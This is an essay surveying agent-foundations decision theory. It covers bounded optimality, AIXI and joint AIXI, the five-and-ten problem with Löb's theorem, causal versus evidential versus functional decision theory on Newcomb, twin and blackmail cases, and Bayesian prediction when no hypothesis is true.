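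Russell and Subramanian also proved a guarantee for a machine that learns its procedures from experience. Suppose the quality of each learned procedure is within 0.02 of the best one with the same running time, and the machine's estimate of that quality is off by at most 0.01. The resulting program then falls short of the bounded-optimal one by at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04. If the best program has two procedures, and each condition has at most a 1% chance of failing for each procedure, the guarantee holds with more than 96% probability.

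Limits on computation can change the advice a theory gives, as well as reduce the computation needed to produce it. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, players with unlimited computing power always defect in equilibrium. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman about players that are simple machines. If each machine is limited to few enough internal states relative to the number of rounds, an equilibrium exists in which they mostly cooperate.

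Choosing a program is like a person choosing habits instead of judging every act separately. The idea is promising, but Russell and Subramanian built only very simple agents and thought the strict standard would be hard to meet for richer ones. They proposed a weaker standard, under which a program is good enough if, on a machine some fixed number of times faster, it would do at least as well as any rival on the original machine. Their agents are also still dualistic, and a designer outside the environment has to solve the hard problem of finding the best program.

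### Whether there is a theory to find

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo doubted that rationality has a precise theory. He called the view that it does "realism about rationality". *Something like realism about rationality*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, quotes him describing it as the view that reasoning and intelligence are "more like momentum than like fitness". Physicists can define momentum as mass times velocity and prove things about it, but biologists have no simple equation for an organism's fitness, because it depends on almost everything about the organism and its surroundings. Ngo thought that intelligence in humans, animals and neural networks was messy, and that a theory of it would probably be messy too.

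Abram Demski agreed that rationality is closer to fitness but didn't think this made the research less worthwhile. Biologists can't calculate fitness from first principles, yet they need the theory of evolution to explain why different animals have so much in common. They have also built theories on fitness, such as kin selection, which explains why animals make sacrifices for relatives.

A critic replied that people can build complicated things only on ideas that give very precise predictions. A programmer can add two numbers without thinking about the circuits underneath, because the addition almost always works. An engineer who relied on a rough theory of rationality would have to keep checking it. This is a serious objection to using such a theory to design machines. It matters less for advice to people, because the driver with the flat battery takes only one step from theorem to action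 and can notice if it goes wrong.

In a 2025 comment on Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025), Ngo endorsed something very close to the realism he once doubted, and added that people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. He didn't give reasons there for changing his mind, so the change is little evidence for or against realism.

Altair, who studies agents mathematically, couldn't think of an experiment that would help his current work. He compared the work to Alan Turing's theory of what machines can compute, which Turing developed without running experiments. One commenter answered that computation may be unusual in having such a neat theory, and that a theory of agency should already make predictions about humans and existing AI systems. Altair replied that after more than three years he didn't yet have a theory to test, and that he would look for ways to apply one when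 he did. Waiting is reasonable while a researcher is still looking for definitions, but it leaves this work far from meeting the requirement of confirmation in use.

### People with different goals

A reader of Critch's post doubted that people share enough for universal rules of behaviour, citing the "no free lunch" theorems about search and learning. For example, suppose each of two boxes may hold a prize, and all four arrangements are equally likely. The first box opened will hold a prize half the time, whether it is the left or the right. One method can beat the other only if the prizes follow some pattern, such as being more common on the left.

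The reader argued that rules for belief benefit from such patterns because everyone lives in much the same world. Rules for behaviour also depend on goals, which differ between people. Someone who wants to live forever needs mostly different advice from someone who wants to die.

The reader also gave part of the answer, which is that people with very different goals still tend to need accurate beliefs and resources, and many want good relationships, so advice on these can help almost everyone. A rule can also take the goal as an input. If a painting is auctioned and the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidding what the painting is worth to you is good advice whether you want to keep it or destroy it. The objection therefore rules out a single list of recommended acts, but not rules for choosing acts based on one's goals.

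### Whether success can pick the rules

Many people would choose between theories of rationality by asking which one wins. Clifton and DiGiovanni argue that winning can't settle the matter, whichever of four things it means:

- It could mean avoiding choices that are certain to leave you worse off. Too many methods pass this test. Someone who puts the chance of rain somewhere between 20% and 60%, and refuses to name a number, can still avoid sure losses.
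- It could mean doing well in the long run. This requires many attempts and results that one can see.
- It could mean having worked in the past. Gut feeling may be good for judging character and bad for picking shares, so we need some reason to think that whatever made a method work before is still present.
- It could mean recommending what already seems right. But if we judge acts by their consequences, the fact that an act seems right isn't enough to justify a rule that recommends it.

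They conclude that we also need principles we accept for other reasons, such as Occam's razor, the principle that simpler hypotheses deserve more weight.

One reader replied that we accept such principles only because they have worked, and would drop them if they led us astray. Clifton and DiGiovanni had already answered this with Yudkowsky's argument that Occam's razor has worked up to now, but so has the rule "use Occam's razor until tomorrow and then stop". We prefer the first rule because it is simpler, which is itself an application of Occam's razor.

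Clifton and DiGiovanni's argument is sound, but it also applies to the tools for belief. Bayes' rule needs starting probabilities that it can't supply, yet people have used it successfully. The argument has most force for the choices Clifton and DiGiovanni had in mind, such as how to influence the long-term future of AI, where nobody will see the results in time to learn from them. It has less force where people can see their results, as a penalty kicker can by counting his goals.

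### Unfinished projects, plans and simple rules

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what the main gap in the theory of action is. In *Precis of rational powers in action*, Tenenbaum (2023) argues that it is the treatment of ends that take time and aren't exactly specified. For example, someone writing a book usually hasn't decided how long or how good it must be, or when it must be ready.

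Tenenbaum imagines someone who is baking a cake and pauses to listen to the radio. One more millisecond of listening never ruins the cake, and at every moment the baker would rather go on listening. If he always does what he prefers, he never finishes the cake. Tenenbaum argues that there is no best moment to stop. The baker may stop while he would still prefer to listen, and at some point he must. He can therefore be irrational over the whole afternoon without making a mistake at any one moment. If Tenenbaum is right, "satisficing", or settling for what is good enough, would be rational even for someone with unlimited brainpower.

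A decision theorist could answer that each moment of delay makes the cake very slightly worse or later, and that the baker should stop delaying when this outweighs the pleasure of the radio. This answer works only if he has exact preferences between slightly worse cakes and slightly more radio. Tenenbaum thinks a theory of instrumental rationality should not require such preferences, and Thornley's example of the egg and the album suggests that people can manage without them.

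Tenenbaum's theory starts from actions already under way, and Brunero, in *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*, considers this too narrow. Suppose a man decides to swim in tomorrow's race and knows he must register online. If registration is about to close and he still doesn't intend to register, he seems irrational, although he has done nothing towards the race yet. Tenenbaum can reply that forming the intention counts as the start of the action, with a gap before the next step. Brunero answers that if the man never takes any step, there is no action for the gap to be part of.

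The philosopher Michael Bratman treats planning as central because people have little time to deliberate and need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. A woman who decides on Monday to visit her sister on Saturday can stop deliberating about the weekend and turn down invitations that clash, and her sister can buy food for the visit. Her decision on Monday then partly determines what it is rational for her to do on Saturday. Gustafsson's money pump leaves out this influence of earlier decisions, since his professor considers only the offers still to come. Unlike Bratman, Tenenbaum thinks a theory of rationality does not need intentions about the future as a separate element.

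The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer judges the rationality of simple rules by how well they fit the environments where people use them. One of his rules, "take-the-best", compares two options on the most important consideration and ignores the rest unless there is a tie. Suppose a tenant is comparing two flats on rent, commute, light and noise, and their true importance to her is 8, 4, 2 and 1. If one flat has the lower rent, it gains 8 points, and the other can gain at most 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 from everything else. Looking only at the rent therefore gives the same answer as adding everything up, with one comparison instead of four.

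The rule can fail if only rent, commute and light matter and their weights are 4, 3 and 3. A flat with lower rent then scores 4 and loses to one with a better commute and better light, which scores 6. The tenant needs some idea of how unequal the weights are before she can trust the rule. With simple rules, as with Russell and Subramanian's programs, one therefore has to work out what kind of environment one is in.

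## Choosing an action when the agent is part of the world

A tenant comparing flats can list her options and say roughly what each would lead to. Nobody yet has a satisfactory theory of how an agent that is part of the world it acts on can do even this.

### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei, the video-game player, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Emmy is an embedded agent. If we picture her as a robot, she differs from Alexei in four ways:

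- She has no fixed inputs and outputs. Her motors warm the room as well as moving her, and a mechanic can change what she does by rewiring her.
- She is smaller than her world, so she can't hold a complete model of it in her head.
- She can reason about herself and try to improve herself, and she can get both wrong.
- She consists of the same kind of parts as everything around her, so whatever can break a chair can break her.

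These features are connected. A world much larger than Emmy may contain a second robot running the same program, and then it isn't clear which outputs are hers.

Mathematicians write Alexei's way of choosing as arg max f(a), the action a for which f(a) is highest. Emmy has no function f to maximise. She will do exactly one thing in her world, and what she does is one more fact about that world. "Take the action with the best consequences" is not yet a definite instruction for her, because it doesn't specify what counts as the consequences of an action she never takes.

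### AIXI

Theorists understand agents like Alexei much better. In 2000 Marcus Hutter described AIXI, an idealised agent that doesn't know which game it is playing and has to learn. In each round it sends out an action a and receives an observation o and a reward r. Its choice in round k, out of m rounds, takes two formulas. The first gives a weight w to each complete history the game might have:

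w = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), added up over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

U is a universal computer, one that can run any program, and ℓ(q) is the length of program q in bits. The sum covers every program that would print exactly these observations and rewards when given these actions. Each program represents a way the world might work, and each extra bit of length halves its weight. This weighting, called the Solomonoff prior, is an exact version of Occam's razor that still gives every computable world some weight.

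The second formula chooses the action:

aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) × w

Each Σ sums over the observations and rewards that might come next, and each max represents AIXI choosing the best action when it gets there. AIXI therefore maximises expected total reward, planning ahead to the last round.

Suppose one round is left and only two programs, 10 and 12 bits long, fit AIXI's observations so far. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, which scale to probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Under the shorter program, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives 0. Under the longer one, the left button gives 0 and the right button gives 5. The expected reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for pressing left and 0.2 × 5 = 1 for pressing right, so AIXI presses right even though the shorter program is four times as likely.

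No computer can run AIXI, because no program can work out what every other program will eventually print. AIXI considers only worlds that some program can generate. No program can generate AIXI's own choices, so AIXI never considers a world that contains itself. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI also assumes nothing in the world can overwrite its way of choosing.

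### Letting AIXI predict itself

The obvious fix is to have AIXI predict its own actions along with everything else. Researchers had usually assumed this would fail, but nobody had proved it. Wyeth and Hutter analysed such an agent, which they call joint AIXI. It applies the Solomonoff prior to the whole record of actions, observations and rewards, as if a single program had generated all of it.

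Joint AIXI can fail to learn one of the simplest possible environments, in which the agent presses 0 or 1 and receives a reward equal to the number it pressed. For some infinite sequences of presses, there are always later rounds in which joint AIXI is appreciably less than certain that the reward will match the press. Ordinary AIXI does learn the pattern, because it gives a fixed positive weight to the program that copies the press as the reward, and that program always predicts correctly.

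Part of the trouble is that some programs stop printing, so joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol add up to less than one. Wyeth and Hutter showed that rescaling them to add up to one is enough for the agent to learn any deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions. They don't know whether this is also true of environments with randomness.

Joint AIXI could still behave well despite the proof of failure. The proof uses sequences of presses that no program could generate, chosen to defeat the predictor, but joint AIXI picks its own presses and might never produce such a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of a variant whose hypotheses include agents as powerful as itself, called reflective AIXI, but reflective AIXI also assumes unlimited computing power.

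### Knowing what one will do

Joint AIXI rates each action by the probability of what happens next, given that action. This requires dividing by zero for any action the agent is certain not to take, as it did for the walker who was sure to take her umbrella. Under standard probability theory, anything that follows logically from what the agent knows has probability 1, so an agent that knows its own program is certain which action it will take and has this problem with all the others.

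One convention is to ignore actions with probability zero, as Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) do in *Functional Decision Theory* when they write out the rule for conditional probabilities. This can lead an agent to choose badly. Suppose an agent is certain that it will take a $5 note rather than the $10 note beside it. It then ignores the option of taking the $10, so it takes the $5, which makes its belief correct.

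Conditional probabilities can mislead even when they are also well defined. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a rational woman choosing between a $1 note and a $100 note. If you learned that she had taken the $1, you might guess that she had a good reason, such as a strange man nearby who was buying $1 notes for $1,000. But if she took the $1 on an ordinary day, she would be $99 worse off than if she had taken the $100. To choose well, she needs a counterfactual, a claim about what would happen if she did something she may not do.

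### The five-and-ten problem

An agent could try to get its counterfactuals from logic. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that has to choose between $5 and $10 and knows the full code of both itself and its world. Call the agent's choice A and the amount it receives U. The world's program is trivial, since U is 5 if A is 5 and 10 if A is 10. The agent's program works like this:

1. Search for proofs of sentences of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
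2. If the search finds a proof with x greater than y, take the $5.
3. Otherwise, take the $10.

If the search is long enough, the agent always finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though taking the $10 pays more.

In standard logic, "if X then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. For example, "If Paris is in Spain, then pigs can fly" is true because Paris isn't in Spain.

The other fact is Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal systems strong enough to reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself. Surprisingly, this means that a consistent system can't prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for every P. If it could prove "if 1 = 2 is provable, then 1 = 2", for example, it could prove that 1 = 2.

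Let S be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose S is provable. The agent will eventually find a proof of S, or of some other sentence with x greater than y, and take the $5.
2. Then A is 5 and U is 5, so the first half of S is true.
3. A is not 10, so the second half of S is true as well, in the same way as the sentence about Paris.
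4. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent's proof system can reach this conclusion too, since it has the code of both programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.
6. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

The agent rejects the $10 because it can prove that taking it would pay nothing, which is true only because the agent rejects the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More time doesn't help the agent, because a longer search is more likely to reach the spurious proof.

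A LessWrong post, *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, objects that the argument conflates a sentence being provable with this particular search finding a proof. Step 1 does depend on how long the agent searches. However, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited memory and time, so limiting the agent's computation does not guarantee that it will avoid spurious proofs.

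Another objection is that the program looks only for reasons to take the $5. A fairer agent would look for any proof about what the two actions pay and act on the first it finds. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the proof that this pays more is very short. But if someone replaces the world's program with a complicated one that gives the same results, that proof gets longer because it must work through the added complexity. The spurious proof hardly gets longer, so the agent finds it first.

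People don't have this trouble. Someone who knows she will take the $10 might think that she would have to be blind to take the $5. This odd prediction is harmless because it supports the right choice. The formal agent can have an equally odd belief about the $10. Demski and Garrabrant don't expect real machines to choose the smaller amount for this reason. They use the example to show that something in human decision-making still lacks a formal description, even when the choice is trivial.

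The right counterfactual seems obvious to a reader who looks at the two programs from outside, mostly because the reader has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, and can imagine putting a different agent in the first one's place. No one makes this division for Emmy, who is part of the world she is reasoning about.

### Adding uncertainty

A natural suggestion is that no real agent is completely certain what it will do, because hardware can fail. This uncertainty removes the division by zero. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) proposes a theory of agents that predict both themselves and their surroundings, and requires every possible history to have positive probability. Including a single hypothesis under which everything happens at random is enough to meet this condition.

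But a well-defined answer can still be bad. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Suppose Emmy is such an agent, and the left path is worth 5 to her and the right path 10, but a damaged Emmy would go on to do harm worth −100. If she goes right, she is almost certainly damaged, so her expected utility from going right is about 10 − 100 = −90. She therefore goes left and gets 5. All her probabilities are correct, but she would have got 10 if she had gone right undamaged.

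Uncertainty doesn't remove spurious proofs either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still rely on a spurious proof when it reasons about the case in which it does.

### Random exploration

Another repair is to make the agent try each action occasionally. Under "epsilon-exploration", it acts at random with some small probability ε, such as 1%. If it faces the five-and-ten problem many times, it will sometimes take the $10 and see that it gets $10. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it might treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing about the ordinary ones. One way to keep exploration unpredictable is to have the agent do something else whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do.

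This works when the consequences depend only on the act. Demski and Garrabrant's example of a security guard shows how it fails otherwise. The guard applies for a job that pays $40,000 a year, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character or can read her code. Suppose she explores by stealing $500 on a random one night in a thousand. The interviewer might overlook such a rare lapse. If so, she only ever sees stealing gain her $500 at no cost. But if she concludes that she should steal whenever she can, the interviewer will see this and she will lose the $40,000. Her data were accurate for random thefts, which nobody could predict, but they misled her about a policy of theft, which the interviewer can predict.

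Exploration has a more ordinary limit too. An agent can't learn by trial what happens when it walks off a cliff.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The interviewer matters because she responds to how the guard makes decisions as well as to what the guard does. In the most extreme version of this, the world contains a copy of the agent. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, a player plays one round against an exact copy of herself in a separate room, and the two cannot communicate. Similar cases could occur in practice. Meulemans and colleagues point out that several AI systems may run the same underlying model, that related organisms share genes, and that unrelated agents may arrive at the same solution to a problem.

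With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, three theories treat the case differently:

- Under causal decision theory, the player compares what her possible acts would cause. Her act has no effect on her twin's, so she holds the twin's move fixed and defects. The twin reasons in the same way, and each gets 1.
- Under evidential decision theory, she picks the act that she would be most pleased to learn she had done. If she cooperates, her twin certainly has too, and she gets 3. If she defects, she gets 1. She cooperates.
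- Under functional decision theory, she asks which output of her decision procedure would be best, knowing that her twin runs the same procedure. She again compares 3 with 1 and cooperates.

Causal decision theory handles the five-and-ten problem well. If we set the agent's choice to 10 and leave the rest of the world as it is, the agent gets 10. But we have to know in advance which part of the world to change. If the agent has a twin that runs the same procedure, there are two such parts, and changing only one produces an impossible situation in which identical procedures give different answers.

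Real people are rarely exact copies. If the twin matches the player's choice with probability p, cooperating has an expected utility of 3p on the evidential view. Defecting yields 1 with probability p and 5 otherwise, so its expected utility is p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p. Cooperating is at least as good when 3p ≥ 5 − 4p, which means p must be at least 5/7, or about 71%.

| Chance of a match | Cooperate | Defect |
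|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 71.4% (5/7) | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 3 | 1 |

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) treats an 80% correlation the same way, so a functional decision theorist would cooperate at that level too. She defects against an opponent who reasons differently.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, two cooperators get $1,000,000 each and two defectors get $1,000 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Cooperation is better when p is above 50.05%.

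The evidential argument for cooperating applies only if your own choice is good evidence of the other player's. Let a be the chance that she cooperates if you do, and b the chance that she cooperates if you don't. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 3a, and defecting has one of 5b + (1 − b) = 1 + 4b. If a is 90% and b is 60%, she is likely to cooperate either way, but defecting is better, at 3.4 against 2.7. If b falls to 40%, cooperating is slightly better, at 2.7 against 2.6. The choices of two strangers who happen to be equally kind may not be correlated strongly enough for the argument to apply.

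The newer theories of embedded agents use evidential reasoning. Wyeth and Hutter note that in joint AIXI, the agent's own action raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted it. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential rule partly because it gives agents new ways to cooperate, and they define "embedded equilibria" for agents that reason this way about one another.

### Why evidence isn't enough

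Evidential decision theory gives much worse advice when a correlation has nothing to do with how anyone decides. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also causes a fatal cancer. People with the lesion get the cancer 99% of the time, and everyone else gets it 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

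Suppose half the population has the lesion, and 90% of people with it smoke, compared with 10% of people without it. The chance of cancer is then about 89% for a smoker and 11% for a non-smoker. The evidential expected utility is about $109,000 for smoking and $892,000 for refraining. The evidential theorist refrains and gives up $1,000 for nothing, because refraining can't remove a lesion. One defence is that she can already feel how much she wants to smoke, so she learns nothing new about the lesion from her choice. But according to Yudkowsky and Soares, an evidential theorist who accepts this defence also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

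In Newcomb's problem, a clear box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the closed box alone or take both boxes. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in if she expected you to take only the closed box. Someone who takes only the closed box expects $990,000, and someone who takes both expects $11,000. A causal theorist takes both anyway, since the choice can't change what is already in the closed box. David Lewis showed that this problem has the same structure as the twin prisoner's dilemma.

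Yudkowsky and Soares think the best agent takes one box and smokes. They support this by asking what a causal theorist would agree to in advance. Before the predictor looks at her, she would bind herself to take one box, because this would cause the predictor to put in the million. She would not bind herself to give up smoking, because this would not prevent cancer.

They say this is because the predictor's forecast depends on the agent's decision procedure and the lesion doesn't. They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work, and one shows 7,336 as the sum of 6,288 and 1,048, the other will too, though neither affects the other. If both happen to be pink, their colors have no such connection. A functional decision theorist imagines her procedure giving a different output, changes everything that depends on that output, and leaves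 everything else the same.

Many causal decision theorists reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor pays people for what they do, regardless of how they decide, and that anyone can take one box.

### Supposing the impossible

The main gap in functional decision theory is the one that the five-and-ten problem exposes. If a procedure outputs "cooperate" on some input, it does so by logical necessity, so supposing that it outputs "defect" is like supposing that 6,288 and 1,048 add up to something other than 7,336. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) shows where this difficulty arises by representing the theory as a causal graph with a separate variable for the agent's decision rule, which she sets instead of her act. If the graph includes only physical causes, her rule has no effect on her twin's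 rule, so she still has no reason to cooperate. To get cooperation, the graph must treat the twin's rule as a logical consequence of hers, which would take "something like a formal theory of logical causality".

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, doubts in *On Functional Decision Theory* that anyone can supply one. Mathematicians do suppose false things, such as that there is a largest prime, but they do it to derive a contradiction, and everything follows from a contradiction. If functional decision theory used the same kind of supposition, "if I took both boxes, the closed box would be empty" and "if I took both boxes, the closed box would hold a million" would both be true.

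Yudkowsky and Soares concede that their theory's main drawback is its lack of an account of how to reason about logically impossible suppositions. They reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is impossible. This is only a partial answer, because those mathematicians don't yet know which one is impossible, while an agent that has read its own code may know exactly what it will output.

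The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), answers the claim that causal decision theorists must suppose impossible things too. The post argues that a causal theorist holds fixed only what her act doesn't cause and needn't hold fixed the initial state of the universe, so she never has to imagine that state leading to one act while she performs another. That seems right for a person choosing a box, but it helps less with a program that can prove from its own code what it will do. In a comment on MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), Demski argued that the problem affects the other theories as well, and that functional decision theory only makes it explicit.

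### Which procedures count as the same

Even with a theory of impossible suppositions, one would still need to know when two systems run the same procedure. The philosopher MacAskill describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and shows none wherever an ordinary one shows a minus sign. The two machines calculate the same thing if the foreign minus sign means "positive", but different things if it has its ordinary meaning. In MacAskill's view, nothing about the machines themselves determines whether they calculate the same thing.

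MacAskill also points out that a predictor needn't copy anyone's reasoning. Perhaps Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and the predictor knows only where you come from. This looks like the lesion case, so a functional decision theorist should apparently take both boxes. But then the right choice depends on how the predictor works, and somewhere between a crude rule of thumb and a full simulation, a tiny change would reverse the right choice. Demski suggested to MacAskill that the theory could accept taking both boxes in such cases. MacAskill thinks it would then lose much of its appeal.

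These objections are weak for two identical machines built to read the same symbols, but much stronger for people, who are alike only in some ways. For example, someone deciding whether to trust a business partner has no agreed way to measure how similarly the two of them reason.

### Blackmail and the bomb

Suppose a blackmailer threatens to ruin you unless you pay $1. She is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and you know you will never be in such a position again. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse, because people who would refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice insane, since it is too late to avoid the threat. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

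MacAskill's case is more extreme. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it, and Right is empty but costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted you would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying she had predicted Right. On his reading of functional decision theory, you should take Left even though you can see the bomb. This violates what he considers a basic principle, that if you know exactly what each option will bring, you should take the best one.

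Demski replied by defending updateless choice, which judges a policy by the odds before the agent sees the note and the bomb. By that standard, a person who always takes Left saves $100 and runs a 1 in 10²⁴ risk of death. The policy is better unless death is worse for her than losing 10²⁶ dollars. Another commenter noticed that the story doesn't specify what the simulated person saw. If she saw no bomb, she would have taken Left, so anyone who does see a bomb knows that the predictor has made a mistake. In that version, both sides agree on taking Right.

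Demski's reply defends the policy well, but it doesn't give the person facing the bomb a reason to reach for it, because she can agree that the policy was a good one to have and still want to live.

### Better acts and better agents

Yudkowsky and Soares's strongest argument for functional decision theory is that people who follow it get more of what they want. Schwarz replies that this depends on how one compares them. Among people already facing a blackmailer, those who pay do better, though those who refuse may do better over a lifetime because they face fewer threats. He also describes a case in which followers of the theory can do worse even over a lifetime. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not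 exist, and he values existing. Under the theory, he should therefore have children and be miserable, while a causal theorist would be free not to.

Someone could also set out to punish functional decision theorists. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases as unfair because the outcome depends on how people decide, not just on what they do. MacAskill objects that they have no exact definition of a fair problem.

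Schwarz would get agents to cooperate by changing what they care about. If a player values her twin's payoff as much as her own, then cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 3 = 6 to her and defecting is worth 5 + 0 = 5. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 0 + 5 = 5 and defecting is worth 1 + 1 = 2. She cooperates either way, without any new theory of choice. Schwarz thinks such agents would often do better than selfish ones in a world like ours.

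MacAskill separates the question of what to do from the question of what sort of person to be. He thinks a causal decision theorist can call defection the right act in a single prisoner's dilemma and still want to be someone who cooperates, perhaps because others can tell what she is like or because she will meet them again. The second question matters more for a guide to behaviour, since people mostly read advice before they need it. But MacAskill expects its answer to be messy and depend on facts about the world and the agent's computing power. He says he follows none of the three theories in daily life, because his brain couldn't do the calculations, and relies on rough rules instead.

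## Forming beliefs about a world too large to model

Causal, evidential and functional decision theorists all weigh outcomes by their probabilities. An agent that is part of its world has trouble getting good probabilities, because the truth about that world is usually not among the hypotheses it can consider.

### Why the true hypothesis is missing

A Bayesian learner's situation is "realizable" if she gives the true hypothesis a prior probability above zero. Alexei, the video-game player, can meet this condition, but Emmy can't, because an exact model of her world would include an exact model of herself, which would take up all the room she has.

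Demski and Garrabrant describe another obstacle, which extra memory wouldn't remove. Suppose a mapmaker wants to show the final route of a road still under construction. If the builders look at her map and then build the road somewhere else, no map she draws can be right.

Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, describes an agent, Omega, that has a perfect model of a man, Bob. Bob can't have a perfect model of Omega, because that model would contain a perfect model of Bob himself. Giving every agent a true hypothesis is even harder when several agents learn about one another.

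One reader of Gelb's essay doubted that a learner must be able to simulate the truth to learn it. Suppose a machine takes any network of points and outputs the size of either the largest group in which all points are joined to each other or the largest group in which none are. Both sizes are infeasible to calculate for large networks, but you can find out which one the machine outputs by giving it 50 points that are all joined to each other. It will output 50 in the first case and 1 in the second. A reply accepted the example but called such cases rare. This seems right for agents in the physical world, since it is very unlikely that anyone could write down a set of hypotheses that includes an exact description of the universe and is still feasible to learn from.

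### What Bayesian learning still guarantees

A learner can predict almost as well as her best hypothesis even if none of her hypotheses is true. To show this, we need to measure how bad a forecast was. If a forecaster gave probability p to what happened, her "log loss" is log₂(1/p) bits, which is 0 if she was certain, 1 if she said 50%, and 2 if she said 25%. Her total loss over a series of observations e is log₂(1/P(e)), where P(e) is the probability she gave to the whole series.

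A Bayesian's P(e) is an average over all her hypotheses, weighted by their priors. Dropping every term except the one for a single hypothesis h can only lower it, so

P(e) ≥ P(h) × P(e | h)

Taking the logarithm of one over each side gives

log₂(1/P(e)) ≤ log₂(1/P(e | h)) + log₂(1/P(h))

The left side is the Bayesian's total loss. The first term on the right is the total loss of someone who believed h from the start. The Bayesian's loss therefore exceeds that person's by at most log₂(1/P(h)), however many observations there are.

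Suppose a resident has eight hypotheses about the weather and gives each a prior of 1/8. None is true, but one assigns 80% probability to what happens on each of the next 100 days. Someone who believed that hypothesis from the start would have a total log loss of 100 × log₂(1/0.8) = 32.2 bits. The resident's loss is at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits higher, or 35.2 bits. Someone who says 50% every day loses 100 bits. After 10,000 days, the resident is still at most 3 bits behind the hypothesis. With the Solomonoff prior, the same kind of guarantee covers every computable way of predicting.

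### What it loses

The guarantee is of little use if all the hypotheses are bad. Gelb gives the example of a learner who assumes that a coin has some fixed bias and thinks all biases equally likely. After seeing s heads in n flips, she gives the next flip a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) of being heads. If heads and tails alternate, her forecast settles at 50%, which is the best that any fixed bias can do. But suppose the coin gives 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last:

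| Flips so far | Heads so far | Forecast of heads | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 67% | 8 tails |
| 15 | 5 | 35% | 16 heads |
| 31 | 21 | 67% | 32 tails |
| 63 | 21 | 34% | 64 heads |

Her forecast never converges, and at the end of each run it favours the side that is about to stop coming up. She is also badly calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time. Here, the share of heads among flips with forecasts close to 60% keeps swinging between about 53% and 82%.

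Demski and Garrabrant add that estimates of averages, hidden causes and causal structure can be wrong. A driver who considers only a flat battery and an empty tank may correctly predict every morning that her car won't start, yet become nearly certain that the battery is flat when the fault is in the starter motor. She then buys a battery she doesn't need. The guarantee doesn't prevent this because it covers only her predictions, not the actions she bases on them. The existing proofs that AIXI acts well all assume realizability.

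A learner can miss even a simple pattern if the pattern covers only some of the observations. Suppose that in a sequence of 0s and 1s, every second digit repeats the one before it, and the other digits can be anything. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that ordinary Solomonoff prediction can fail to learn this pattern. In their proof, they choose the free digits based on the predictor's own forecasts.

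*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) removes this failure with an idealised predictor whose hypotheses can refer to its own forecasts. One such hypothesis is that every second digit repeats the one before it, and that the predictor's own forecasts apply to the rest. The hypothesis and the predictor have the same loss on the other digits, so their losses differ only on the repeated ones. If the hypothesis has a prior of 1/1,024, the predictor's total loss on the repeated digits is at most 10 bits. It can therefore assign a probability of 50% or less to the correct repeated digit at most ten times.

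Kusum also proves that this predictor is calibrated on every sequence, even those for which it has no true hypothesis. An agent can therefore be well calibrated without one. But the predictor relies on a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that use it, and no ordinary computer can reproduce this device exactly.

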